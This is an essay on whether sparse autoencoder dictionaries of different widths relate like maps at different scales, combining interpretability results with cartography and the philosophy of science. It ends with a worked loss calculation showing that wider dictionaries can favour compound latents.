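# Sparse Dictionaries of Different Widths Compared with Maps at Different Scales

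## Sparse dictionaries, their width, and the comparison with maps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. Training produces a dictionary, which is a long list of directions. Adding a few of these directions together in the right amounts approximately reproduces the larger network's activity at a given moment. If the directions have meanings, researchers can use the dictionary to interpret activity that is otherwise a mass of numbers. SAEs have been a leading tool since 2023 in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to explain trained networks by their inner workings.

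The researcher decides in advance how many directions a dictionary will hold, and dictionaries of different sizes contain different lists of directions. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn what the network's own units are. One reply is that the lists are related in the way that maps at different scales are. A world map and a town plan have almost nothing in common, but both can be accurate. Anyone who gives this reply is committed to specific claims about dictionaries, which make sense only once it is clear what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does.

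### Activations, and why single neurons are hard to read

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through one or more layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers for the token, called an activation. We can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. In some layers each number is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to interpret the network is to take one neuron at a time, collect the texts on which it responds strongly, and look for what they share.

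Attempts to interpret individual neurons mostly fail. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One member of the team rated neurons and SAE features for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored zero, meaning he could not even guess its role. The median SAE feature scored 12, on a rubric where the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The gap is large, though the sample was small and the scale subjective.

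The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction, spread over many neurons. A space of several hundred dimensions can hold a great many nearly perpendicular directions, and these interfere little as long as only a few are in use at once. Text usually meets this condition, since hardly any token is part of a DNA sequence, a Hebrew word and a legal citation at the same time. If the hypothesis is right, one should read these directions, but a trained network does not come with a list of them.

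### How an SAE rebuilds an activation

An SAE is an attempt to learn that list. It has two parts. The encoder takes an activation $x$ and computes one number for each entry $i$ of the dictionary:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a learned set of weights, $b_i$ is a learned offset, and ReLU turns any negative result into zero. An entry is therefore either silent or active to some positive degree. The decoder then adds up the directions $d_i$, each in the amount that the encoder gave it, together with a fixed offset $b$:

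$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The result $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activation, and $F$ is the number of entries. Training adjusts all the weights, over a very large sample of activations (8 billion of them for Bricken and colleagues), so as to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i} f_i(x)\, \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

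The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount proportional to how active each entry is. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty. This version of the loss comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model made by Anthropic. They multiply by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to compensate, without changing the rebuilt activation.

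In a toy case, activations have only two numbers, the dictionary has the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero. The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, and it is also 5 times the third. Both descriptions are exact, so the reconstruction error is zero, but the penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second. Training on many such activations will favour the description with one active entry.

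The loss does not refer to meaning, so people assign meanings to the dictionary's entries afterwards, either by reading the texts on which an entry is active or by having a language model read those texts and propose a label.

From here on, a latent is an entry of the dictionary, meaning a direction together with the learned rule for when it is active. A feature is a property that the studied network itself represents, if there are such units. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) criticize a related confusion, in which the word sometimes means a component inside the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An SAE always yields latents, whatever it is trained on, so their existence does not show that any of them are features. Bricken and colleagues said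 they were agnostic about whether networks are in some basic sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought that finding similar latents in separately trained networks supported the first view.

### Width and L0

The width of a dictionary is the number of latents in it, written $F$ in the equations. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input.

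The researcher chooses the width directly but, with the loss above, controls L0 only through λ. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and usually a worse reconstruction. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active latents on each input, so the researcher can set L0 directly. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in all three an average of fewer than 300 were active per token.

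A dictionary's nominal width can overstate how many of its latents are in use. About 65% of the latents in the 34-million dictionary were dead, meaning that they did not activate on any token in a sample of ten million, compared with 35% in the middle dictionary and 2% in the narrowest. The widest dictionary therefore had about 12 million live latents.

Templeton and colleagues had no gold-standard measure of a dictionary's quality, so they used the training loss as a stand-in. By that measure, the best number of latents grew steadily with the computing budget. Even the method that came closest to choosing a width on principle therefore gave an answer that depended on the team's computing budget, not on the network alone. Wider dictionaries do preserve more information. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the rebuilt ones, the dictionary of 4,096 latents preserved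 79% of the layer's contribution to predicting text, and the dictionary of 131,072 preserved 94.5%.

### What changes when the dictionary widens

The best-known example concerns base64, a code that writes arbitrary computer data as strings of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. In the 512-wide dictionary of Bricken and colleagues, one latent was active on base64 strings, apparently on every token. In the 4,096-wide dictionary, three latents were active on these strings. One responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third had no obvious pattern until the team noticed that it responded strongly to a token that decodes to six spaces. They decoded its top examples and found ordinary text (ASCII, the standard code for English characters) encoded in them. The top examples for the other two latents contained none. The 16,384-wide dictionary had many more base64 latents.

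In feature splitting, several specific latents in a wider dictionary replace one broad latent in a narrower one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent replaced by separate latents for question marks, periods and commas.

The three base64 latents differ in their effects as well as their labels. The latent for digits supports another digit coming next much less than the other two do. This is because the tokenizer would have joined two neighbouring digits into one token, so a lone digit is a sign that a non-digit follows. The SAE's training makes no use of the network's predictions, so a finer distinction that also appears in those predictions is some evidence that the network makes this distinction. However, this is one hand-picked example from a very small model.

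Latents can merge as well as split from one dictionary width to the next. Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific prose through three widths, linking latents that tended to be active on the same tokens, and found a structure "more complex than a tree". Latents in the wider dictionaries were generally more specific. For instance, a latent for "the" in mathematical writing promoted continuations like "denominator", while a descendant for "the" in machine-learning writing promoted "dataset" and "classifier".

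A wider dictionary can also contain latents that don't correspond to any in a narrower one. Templeton and colleagues found both such latents and latents that had split in one neighbourhood of their dictionaries. The dictionary with 1 million latents had a single latent for San Francisco, which split into two in the 4 million dictionary and eleven in the 34 million dictionary. Nearby, the two wider dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and nothing in the narrowest one resembled them.

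They then tested this more systematically, using chemical elements among other concepts. For each element, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, took the five most active latents on the last token, had a language model describe what each latent responds to, and asked a human rater whether any description singled out that element. Elements that come up often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not, and wider dictionaries covered rarer elements. Cities, animals and foods followed the same pattern. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one over the number of working latents. By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with roughly a billion working latents.

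In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues (2025) cite the elements and base64 as a challenge to the idea that SAEs find one privileged set of units. However, a missing latent does not necessarily mean that the network lacks the information. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but even the 34-million-latent dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The rebuilt activation may also contain the information, because several broader latents can together pick out a specific thing. In an example from Templeton and colleagues, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are enough to identify New York City.

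### The 2023 conjecture

Bricken and colleagues offered an explicitly conjectural explanation for splitting. They supposed that there is "some idealized set of features that dictionary learning would return" if the dictionary's size were unlimited, and that these "true features" (the quotation marks are theirs) often form tight clusters of similar directions. A dictionary with too few latents to represent them all would instead learn broader, less specific features that cover "approximately the same territory".

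If that is so, they added, finding the correct number of latents matters less than it first seems to, and a narrow dictionary can serve as a summary of a wide one. It would also explain why their narrowest dictionaries had latents that were active on a single token, such as the letter P at the start of a word, wherever it occurred. It was hard to see why a network would use capacity for that. Wider dictionaries instead had many latents for P in different contexts, with different effects on the output, so the single P latent looks like a blurred version of many useful ones.

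The conjecture treats every other dictionary as an approximation to the unlimited one. This differs somewhat from the comparison with maps that the word "territory" suggests, because people who defend a small-scale map do not usually think of it as a failed attempt at a larger-scale one.

### The comparison with maps

In its strongest form, the comparison treats dictionaries of different widths as maps of the same place at different scales. A world map marks London with a dot, while a street plan of London has thousands of lines and no dot. The two maps share almost no symbols, but both are right, because the dot and the streets all stand for something real. A mapmaker who leaves the streets off the world map isn't denying that they exist. Nor does a map have one true scale, since the scale someone needs depends on whether they are crossing an ocean or looking for a pharmacy. On this view,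 a latent for base64 is related to a latent for digits within base64 as the dot is to a street. The list of latents changes when the researcher changes the width, but that doesn't make the latents inventions, just as choosing a map's scale doesn't make its contents inventions.

A sceptic says that if the latents vary with a setting, the setting produced them. A defender answers that a setting can determine which real things a description includes. Both are possible in principle, and the variation alone does not show which is true.

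No signed paper or essay making this case for SAEs has been found, so it is best not attributed to anyone in particular. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025) use the word "map" in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, but for a chart of the 16,384 latents in one dictionary, with no second scale to compare. An unsigned web page, *scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, makes the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion. Its writer imagines zooming in on a coastline until the bays dissolve into rocks, and takes this to show that latents are often artifacts of the chosen width. The page carries no authority, and its argument is weak even for coastlines, since a bay too large to fit on the sheet is still a bay. It is harder to say whether the same is true of a broad latent that a wider dictionary no longer contains.

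The map comparison rests on a position in the philosophy of science called perspectival realism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* describes it as an attempt to combine the claim that our theories track a world independent of our minds with the claim that our knowledge always comes from some standpoint, with its own instruments, models and purposes. Ronald Giere, who brought the idea into current debate, compared science with colour vision. What a creature sees depends on the light and its eyes, but it still sees a real world. Giere also used the example of brain scans. A CAT scan uses X-rays to build an image of the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show where the brain is active, and the two pictures differ because the instruments respond to different things. A description can therefore depend on a standpoint and still be true of the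 same world that other standpoints describe.

A well-known objection to this position is that selection can explain why two descriptions differ but not why they conflict, because no object has incompatible properties for the descriptions to select from. Margaret Morrison made this objection using the atomic nucleus, for which physicists have more than two dozen models, most of them incompatible with one another. One treats the nucleus as a drop of classical liquid and predicts well, although physicists know that the nucleus is a quantum object. She argued that to call each model a true perspective is only to say that it is useful. A defender of the map comparison therefore has to show that dictionaries of different widths differ as CAT and PET scans do, without contradicting each other as the nuclear models do.

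Williams and colleagues point out that feature splitting is a problem only for those who assume that a network has one true decomposition, and they see little reason to assume this. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports explanation, prediction and intervention, so the best choice can vary with the purpose. This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it is a weaker claim than the map comparison, under which every dictionary is accurate. A decomposition can be useful without being accurate, just as a schematic map can get its users to the right station while being badly wrong about distances.

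### Four conditions

Maps of one country at several scales can all be trusted together because of how they are made. We can describe that background as four conditions, though real maps meet them only up to a point. For the comparison to hold, dictionaries would have to meet the same conditions.

1. One territory. All the maps show the same ground, which was there before the surveyors arrived. The dictionaries must likewise describe one thing, namely the features of one network at one layer. Training them on the same activations does not guarantee this by itself, since activations reflect the text that went into the network as well as what the network does with it, as Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. Latents that answered to nothing the network represents would violate the condition.

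2. One projection. A projection is the rule that carries points on the globe to points on flat paper, and maps that share one can be compared without allowing for a change of shape. For an SAE the counterpart is everything besides width that affects the list: the data, the form of the encoder, the sparsity setting, the random starting weights. Holding these steady is not trivial, because a fixed λ keeps the price of activity constant and may still let L0 drift as the dictionary widens. The condition would fail if two dictionaries of equal width, trained on the same activations, divided them up along different lines.

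3. Known rules linking the scales. Cartographers get from a detailed map to a coarser one by selecting, simplifying, merging, enlarging and moving things, which they call cartographic generalization. A reader who knows the rules can work out what a symbol on the coarse map stands for on the fine one. The same should go for a narrow latent and the wider dictionary, and splits that also merge are no obstacle as long as some stated rule yields them. A narrow latent that no such rule could derive from the wider dictionary would be a violation.

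4. Accuracy at each scale. A map may leave things out, but what it does show has to be right at its own level of detail. For a dictionary this means that a latent which appears to stand for female names should be active on female names. A breach would be absorption, in which a general latent falls silent on some of its own cases because a more specific latent has taken them over, as if a map of France had a blank where Paris should be on the grounds that a plan of Paris exists.

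## What maps at different scales share, and what they distort

Real maps meet the four conditions only roughly, and a fault that good maps also have cannot by itself count against dictionaries. Cartographers introduce most of the distortion when they flatten a curved surface and when they fit symbols onto a sheet too small for them. On a map of a single valley, the shortage of space causes far more distortion than the flattening.

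### A road, a river and a railway in one valley

The Swiss national maps, which swisstopo's *Map reading* (2025) explains for hikers, come in seven scales from 1:10,000 to 1:1 million. A square kilometre of Switzerland takes up 16 square centimetres on the 1:25,000 sheet and one square centimetre on the 1:100,000 sheet. Symbols cannot shrink in proportion, because they have to stay visible. *Generalization in cartography* describes a highway 27 metres wide that becomes a line 1 mm thick on a 1:300,000 map, where 1 mm represents 300 metres.

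Suppose a river, a railway and a road run side by side along a valley floor 300 metres wide. The railway is in the middle, and its centre is 50 metres from the centre of each neighbour. At 1:25,000 the floor is 12 mm wide on paper and the centres are 2 mm apart, so three lines half a millimetre thick fit easily. At 1:300,000 the floor is only 1 mm wide, but three such lines, with quarter-millimetre gaps to keep them distinct, take up 2 mm.

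The cartographer has several main ways to fit features onto a smaller-scale map. Selection removes farm tracks, isolated barns and any island in the river below a set size, say 2 square millimetres on the map. Simplification removes the river's smaller bends, which on a computer means deleting points from the list that makes up the line. Merging turns the houses of a village into one solid block. Exaggeration widens each of the three lines until it covers the equivalent of 150 metres on the ground.

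The remaining distortion is displacement. The US Geological Survey (USGS) usually keeps one feature, such as a railway, in its true place and moves its neighbours by the smallest amount that leaves every symbol legible. In the invented valley, the river and the road each end up 225 metres from the railway instead of 50. The three lines together cover 600 metres of ground, twice the width of the valley floor, so the cartographer has to push the valley sides apart as well. *Generalization in cartography* lists this stretching of a narrow valley among its ordinary examples of exaggeration.

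The finished map correctly shows the railway running between the river and the road, and all three going up the same valley, but the distance it shows from the railway to the road is off by a factor of four and a half. USGS puts "errors" in quotation marks when discussing such shifts and regards them as unavoidable at reduced scales.

Published maps show the same effects. Monmonier compares two topographic maps of the area near Northumberland, Pennsylvania, in *Elements of the Map* and the chapter after it in his book *How to Lie with Maps*. The 1:250,000 map omits most of the streets that appear on the 1:24,000 map, all the individual buildings, and an island in the middle of the river. The railway and highway that cross the river are also smoother and farther apart on the 1:250,000 map, which makes room for bridge symbols.

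He also describes enhancement, an operation that adds detail. A cartographer may give a stream some typical meander loops, or make a shoreline look more coast-like, so that people recognise the symbol more easily. These loops are artifacts in the full sense, because the drawing procedure produced them and they correspond to no bend in the stream. The displaced road is a milder case, because the road exists and the map only puts it in the wrong place. Similarly, a latent could correspond to a feature of the network but point in a somewhat wrong direction, or it could correspond to nothing in the network.

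### How many objects stay on the map

Cartographers have a rule of thumb for how much to leave out. Raposo (2017), in *Scale and Generalization*, calls it the most famous of the procedures that depend on a measured change of scale. Töpfer and Pillewizer published it in 1966, and cartographers know it as the radical law, after the root sign:

$$n_f = n_a\sqrt{\frac{M_a}{M_f}}$$

Here $n_a$ is the number of objects on the source map, $n_f$ is the number to keep on the new map, and $M_a$ and $M_f$ are their scale denominators. From 1:25,000 to 1:100,000, the root is √(25,000/100,000), or one half, so 400 farmhouses become 200. Making a 1:50,000 map in between gives the same result, because each step keeps about 71% of the objects.

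The space on the map for those farmhouses has shrunk to a sixteenth of what it was. The half that remain are therefore eight times as crowded as before, so selection alone is not enough and the other operations have to follow.

The law is empirical. *The Fractal Nature of Maps and Mapping* (2014) notes that the law's originators arrived at it without reference to how the sizes of geographic features are distributed, and that several versions exist for different circumstances. The law gives only the number of objects to keep, so a cartographer needs another rule to decide which ones.

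Jiang, Liu and Jia (2011), in *Scaling of Geographic Space as a Universal Rule for Map Generalization*, propose a rule for choosing which objects to keep on a smaller-scale map. Because small things far outnumber large ones in most landscapes, the rule is to rank the objects by some measure, keep those above the average, and repeat the process on the kept objects for each smaller scale. They tried this on the whole Swedish street network, which they had assembled into 166,479 streets. Ranking by length kept 25,350 streets (15%) at the first step and 1,249 after three steps. Ranking by the number of other streets each one meets kept 47,021 (28%) at the first step and 4,235 after three. Even with the same data and a completely explicit rule, the mapmaker's choice of measure changed which streets were kept.

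Brewer, Stanislawski and colleagues (2012), in *Multiscale Design for The National Map of the United States*, compared the radical law with working practice, using roads around Atlanta. A program from the mapping company Esri thinned the network by calculating routes through it and hiding roads that served only short routes. The team then used the law in reverse to calculate which scale suited each thinned network, measuring total road length instead of the number of roads. With a minimum route of 500 metres, the law gave 1:49,209, compared with 1:50,000 in Esri's guidance. With a minimum of 6,000 metres, it gave 1:278,117, compared with 1:600,000. The two scales agree closely for detailed maps and differ by a factor of about two for coarse ones.

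The same experiment produced an artifact. When the team used one minimum route length everywhere, differences in road density faded as the thinning went on, until densely and sparsely built districts looked alike. The map contained no false roads, and the evenness came entirely from applying one setting to places that differ. The team's remedy was to treat dense and sparse areas separately, or to thin within each category of road.

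So the rules that link one map scale to another are looser than the condition of known rules suggests. They conflict with each other, they have adjustable settings, and Raposo reports that production work still usually includes some inspection and editing by hand. But cartographers do have a record of derivation. They make the coarse map from more detailed data, and several European mapping agencies keep databases that hold multiple representations of each object for this purpose. A reader can trace a block on the 1:100,000 map back to the buildings that were merged to make it. A narrow dictionary and a wide one would need to have a similar record of derivation, which is a more modest requirement than a single law of generalization.

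### Flattening the globe

Projection causes a different kind of distortion, which a larger map would not remove. Carl Friedrich Gauss proved in 1827 that the curvature of a surface depends only on distances measured within the surface. A sphere of radius $R$ has curvature $1/R^2$, and a plane has curvature zero. Scaling every distance on the sphere by the same factor changes its curvature but leaves it positive, so no flat map can keep all distances in proportion.

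The equator, for example, is about 40,000 km long, and every point on it is about 10,000 km from the North Pole, measured along the ground. On a flat surface, a circle with a radius of 10,000 km has a circumference of about 62,800 km. A map centred on the pole can therefore have the right radius or the right circumference, but not both. The discrepancy shrinks quickly with the size of the circle. For a circle 300 km across it is less than one part in ten thousand, so users of town plans can ignore it.

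A flat map can't preserve every property of the globe, so cartographers choose which to keep. Monmonier describes the two main choices. An equal-area projection keeps areas in proportion, so South America is eight times as large as Greenland, as it is on the globe. A conformal projection keeps the angle at which any two lines cross, so small shapes look right. On Mercator's projection, the best-known conformal one, Greenland appears as large as South America.

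No projection can keep both angles and areas. Near any point, a projection stretches the ground by a factor $h$ in one direction and $k$ at right angles to it. Keeping angles requires $h = k$ everywhere, and keeping areas requires the product $hk$ to be the same everywhere. If both hold, $h$ and $k$ are equal and constant across the map, so the map keeps all distances in proportion, which Gauss's theorem shows is impossible. At 60° north, for example, Mercator's projection, which keeps angles, stretches the ground by a factor of two in both directions and so quadruples areas. An equal-area map on a cylinder stretches it by two from east to west and halves it from north to south.

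A projection can also create a pattern that is not on the ground. In an example from Monmonier, each dot on a map stands for 500,000 pigs, and two regions of equal size have 20 million pigs each. If the projection draws one region at two square centimetres and the other at one, the first will look half as densely stocked. The contrast disappears on an equal-area map.

Navigators use two badly distorted maps together. On a Mercator map, a straight line is a course with a constant compass bearing. On a gnomonic map, which shows less than half the globe, a straight line is the shortest route. The navigator draws the shortest route on the gnomonic map, copies a few points of it onto the Mercator map, and joins them with straight lines, which are easy to steer. The route looks very different on the two maps, but each point has a latitude and longitude, so the navigator can copy it from one map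 to the other.

Maps that belong together therefore need not share a projection. Cartographers commonly use cylindrical projections for world maps, conic ones for countries in the middle latitudes, and flat planes for the polar regions, so an atlas that follows their advice uses all three types. In the 1920s, J. Paul Goode even joined two projections within one world map, one for the tropics and another beyond about 40° of latitude. But the maps do need a known way to convert positions between them. Swiss sheets carry a national coordinate grid with its reference point in Berne, so a summit has the same coordinates on every sheet that shows it. Similarly, dictionaries that divide up activations differently could still belong to one series, as long as someone could state the conversion between them.

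### A length and an average that depend on the mapmaker

Some quantities have no value until someone has chosen a scale. Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who studied the causes of war, noticed that neighbouring states published different lengths for the same border. Portugal gave 987 km for its border with Spain, and Spain gave 1,214. He then measured coasts and borders on maps by walking a pair of dividers along them, and found that the total grew as he set the dividers closer together, because shorter steps follow more of the bays and headlands. For a step of length $G$, the measured length was close to

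$$L(G) = c\,G^{\,1-D}$$

where $c$ and $D$ are constants for a given coast. In *How Long Is the Coast of Britain?* (1967), Benoit Mandelbrot interpreted $D$ as a dimension that need not be a whole number. For the west coast of Britain $D$ is about 1.25, which means that steps one sixteenth as long give twice the length. For the much smoother coast of South Africa it is about 1.02, and the same change of step adds only about 6%.

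The Koch curve, which Jiang and colleagues use as a model of geographic detail, can serve as an idealised coast. It starts as a straight segment, which is replaced with four segments, each a third as long. Repeating this on every new segment multiplies the total length by 4/3, so the length grows without limit while the curve stays within a small area. Measuring the curve in finer detail therefore never converges on a true length. Real coasts also get longer when measured in finer detail across the range of scales that maps cover, though this cannot continue forever.

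The coastline is the best case in cartography for the defender of dictionaries. Asking how many features a layer has might be like asking how long a coast is. If so, a count that keeps rising with dictionary width would be no more alarming than Richardson's figures. But Richardson's lengths change with the measuring step in a regular way that one exponent summarises, and a defender would need to find comparable regularity in dictionaries. Most facts about a coast also don't vary with scale as its length does. A cape has the same location whatever the scale of the map, so two maps that put it in different counties cannot both be right.

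Averages over districts are less comfortable for maps. Raposo defines the modifiable areal unit problem as a change in computed results that comes from grouping the same data differently. The results can change with the size of the zones, which is the scale effect, or with their boundaries, which is the zone effect. Imagine a town with four districts of equal population and the following unemployment rates:

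| | West | East |
|---|---|---|
| North | 2% | 10% |
| South | 4% | 8% |

Correct averages can make the same town look uniform or divided, depending on how a cartographer draws the zones. Splitting the town into north and south gives 6% in each zone, so the map looks uniform, while splitting it into west and east gives 3% and 9%. Treating the whole town as a single zone gives 6% again and shows no variation.

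The zone effect is closer to the sceptic's worry than any change in how a coastline is drawn. The two-zone maps use the same scale, data and procedure, yet give different pictures. A reader with the four original figures can see how both maps came about, but a reader with only the maps cannot tell which division follows a real boundary in the town, or whether either does. Researchers with two equally wide dictionaries that group the same activations differently would have the same problem unless they had something like the four original figures.

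### What philosophers have made of maps

Philosophers of science have long used maps to argue that a description can be partial, and shaped by someone's interests, and still be true. Winther's *Models and Maps* traces this comparison through two generations of philosophers. Stephen Toulmin wrote in 1953 that surveyors have to choose a scale, a projection and a set of signs before they can begin. He argued that these choices do not make the map false, because no map can be made without them. Nelson Goodman thought a map should be judged by whether it is useful and accurate in the way its maker intended, and not faulted for failing to reproduce other features of the land, such as turning green in the spring.

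Ronald Giere used both maps and colour vision to make this point. Philip Kitcher went further in 2001. In Winther's account, Kitcher holds that the London Underground map is exact, not merely a good approximation, because it contains no errors when judged by its intended content and reading conventions. The intended content is the stations, the lines and their connections. Under the reading conventions, users ignore the distances on paper and don't expect coloured tunnels.

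Kitcher's argument depends on fixing the conventions before checking the map. If a mapmaker could decide afterwards which marks count and what they stand for, any scribble would be exact. This is a serious problem for dictionaries, because people give latents their meanings after training. It isn't fatal, though, because a researcher can choose a label based on one batch of text and test it on another.

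Helen Longino's version is more cautious. She uses "conformation" to cover several ways a representation can succeed, including truth, similarity and shared structure, and says that a representation conforms to a certain degree and in particular respects. Mercator's map and the equal-area Peters map both conform to the Earth, but in different respects. Anyone who calls a dictionary accurate likewise has to specify in what respect, because a dictionary could rebuild activations well and still suffer from absorption.

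Karl Popper disliked comparing theories to maps because he thought maps only describe, whereas theories are systems of statements that argue and explain. His objection is weaker when dictionaries are compared to maps, since a dictionary is a list of directions, which is already a description. But it still applies to anyone who expects the list alone to explain what the network does.

Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, objects to the conclusion Giere and others drew from examples like these, that we can know only facts that hold relative to some perspective. He accepts that different representations give different and even conflicting views. But he points out that the familiar comparison of map projections assumes we can know more than that. People can say that Mercator's map is better on shapes and the Peters map better on areas only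 because continents have shapes and areas that do not depend on either map.

He then responds to the arguments for perspectivism. One is that every instrument detects only some aspects of a thing. He replies that a partial truth is still simply true, as a witness can tell the truth without telling the whole truth. Another is that scientists use models that contradict each other. For example, they treat water as a continuous medium when they study how it flows and as a collection of particles when they study how a chemical spreads through it. Chakravartty answers by appealing to dispositions, tendencies to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water already saturated with it, and nobody concludes that salt has contradictory properties. In the same way, he argues, seemingly incompatible models describe how one thing behaves under different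 conditions, and those descriptions are true from any perspective.

This gives a defender of dictionaries an easy answer to Morrison's objection about the nucleus, but the answer proves very little. It is true from any perspective that a certain training procedure, applied to certain activations at a width of 4,096, yields a certain latent. That would be just as true if the latent were an artifact. The fact concerns the network and the procedure together, while the dispute is about which of them is responsible for the latent.

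A perspectivist can reply to Chakravartty that surveyors measured the areas of the continents with instruments and methods that have their own limits, so the supposedly neutral facts come from one more perspective. Giere writes, in a sentence Chakravartty quotes, that knowledge "comes from one perspective or another, not from no perspective at all". Longino likewise holds that measurements do not make sense apart from the contexts that produced them. This reply is right about how people come to know the areas, but it does not show that the areas themselves depend on a perspective. Giere told Chakravartty that he preferred the weaker claim about the limits of knowledge.

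The two sides give much the same practical advice for judging dictionaries. Chakravartty would check two conflicting maps against the ground, while a perspectivist would check them against surveys made by another method. Neither would resolve the conflict by comparing the maps with each other. Similarly, a second dictionary trained by the same method on the same activations is not much of an independent perspective, since it may repeat the first one's mistakes.

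### Survey, rules and legend

Maps also contain artifacts, such as invented meanders, false contrasts in the density of pigs, and valleys drawn at twice their true width. People can tolerate these artifacts because maps have three safeguards: an independent survey, published rules and a legend. This raises the question of whether dictionaries have equivalent safeguards.

USGS has tested the accuracy of its maps systematically since 1958. For each test, staff pick at least 20 well-defined points on the map, such as road intersections, and locate them with a more accurate survey than the one used to make the map. At least 90% of the points must be within 1/50 of an inch of their correct positions on paper, which is 40 feet on the ground at 1:24,000. The agency tests only a tenth of its mapping projects. It can run these tests because the ground can still be measured after the map is made.

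The test is less strict than it sounds. Monmonier points out that the remaining 10% of points may be wrong by any amount, and that the guidelines encourage checkers to ignore features that a cartographer may have moved to avoid an overlap. The road in the invented valley is 175 metres out of place, or 0.58 mm on the map, which is slightly more than 1/50 of an inch, but it would not count against the map. For a real map, accuracy at each scale therefore means accuracy in the places where the cartographer didn't have to move anything.

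Names and categories on a map get no numerical test. USGS says that its mapmakers depend on local sources for the names of features and the classification of roads and woodland, and that these sources are sometimes wrong. A map's safeguards are therefore strongest for positions and weakest for what things are, but nearly all the claims researchers make about latents concern what a latent represents, such as base64 or earthquakes. A low reconstruction error does not show that any particular latent corresponds to a feature. An independent survey would have to identify features in some other way.

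Published rules let a reader work out why something is missing from a map. Under the standard that USGS (2003) issued jointly with the US Forest Service, an area where a river divides into interlacing channels gets its own symbol on a 1:24,000 map only if it has at least five channels and is at least 1,760 feet across at its narrowest. According to Monmonier, maps at this scale also leave out woods smaller than one acre unless they serve as landmarks or shelterbelts. A reader who knows this will not assume that a white patch has no trees. The closest equivalent for dictionaries so far is the rough relation that Templeton and colleagues found between how often a concept occurs and whether it has a latent. That relation is an observation made after training, and its exceptions are unexplained.

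A map's legend defines its symbols before anyone uses the map. On US topographic maps, according to USGS's *US Topo Map Symbol Guide*, a solid blue line is a stream that flows all year. On Swiss maps, swisstopo explains, upright lettering marks a place that shares its name with the municipality, italics mark other settlements, and larger lettering means more inhabitants. American legends must also include information about the map itself. Mapmakers must note in the legend that a map meets the accuracy standard if it does, and leave out any mention of the standard if it doesn't. They must also state when a map is a considerable enlargement of a coarser one, so that readers don't assume it is more detailed than it is. Latents are labelled only after training, and their labels are closer to a traveller's guesses about unfamiliar symbols than to a legend.

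## What the training objective rewards as a dictionary widens

The training loss has terms for reconstruction error and activity, but none for detail. A wider dictionary can lower the activity term just by combining properties that a narrower one already covered, so extra latents don't always add detail. This makes the map comparison much harder to defend, because a cartographer uses the extra room on a larger sheet for detail.

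### Three colours and three shapes

Leask and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six latents can have one for each colour and one for each shape, so a blue square activates two of them. A dictionary of nine latents can have one for each combination, so a blue square activates only one.

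We can work out which description has the lower loss. Suppose that the six properties have perpendicular directions of length 1, that the offset is zero, and that the activation for a blue square is $d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}$. The separate latents rebuild it exactly, with a coefficient of 1 each. The combined latent has the direction

$$d_{\text{blue square}} = \frac{d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

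where dividing by √2 gives it length 1 like the others. It also rebuilds the activation exactly, with a coefficient of √2. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the penalty differs:

$$\text{separate: } \lambda(1 + 1) = 2\lambda \qquad\qquad \text{combined: } \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$$

The compound lowers the loss by about 0.59λ on every blue square, and compounds for the other eight combinations of colour and shape lower it by the same amount on their own inputs. The dictionary that keeps colour and shape separate therefore has the higher loss, even though this network represents them separately by construction.

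An ordinary encoder can produce such a latent. With weights $\sqrt{2}\,(d_{\text{blue}} + d_{\text{square}})$ and an offset of $-\sqrt{2}$, it outputs √2 on a blue square and exactly zero on a blue circle or a red square.

The nine latents carry no more information than the six, since both sets distinguish the same nine cases. The nine incur a smaller penalty because the loss penalises activity but not the number of latents, which the researcher has already fixed. The reduction is larger when more properties occur together. Four properties with ten values each need only 40 separate latents, with a penalty of 4λ, but 10,000 compound latents would halve that penalty.

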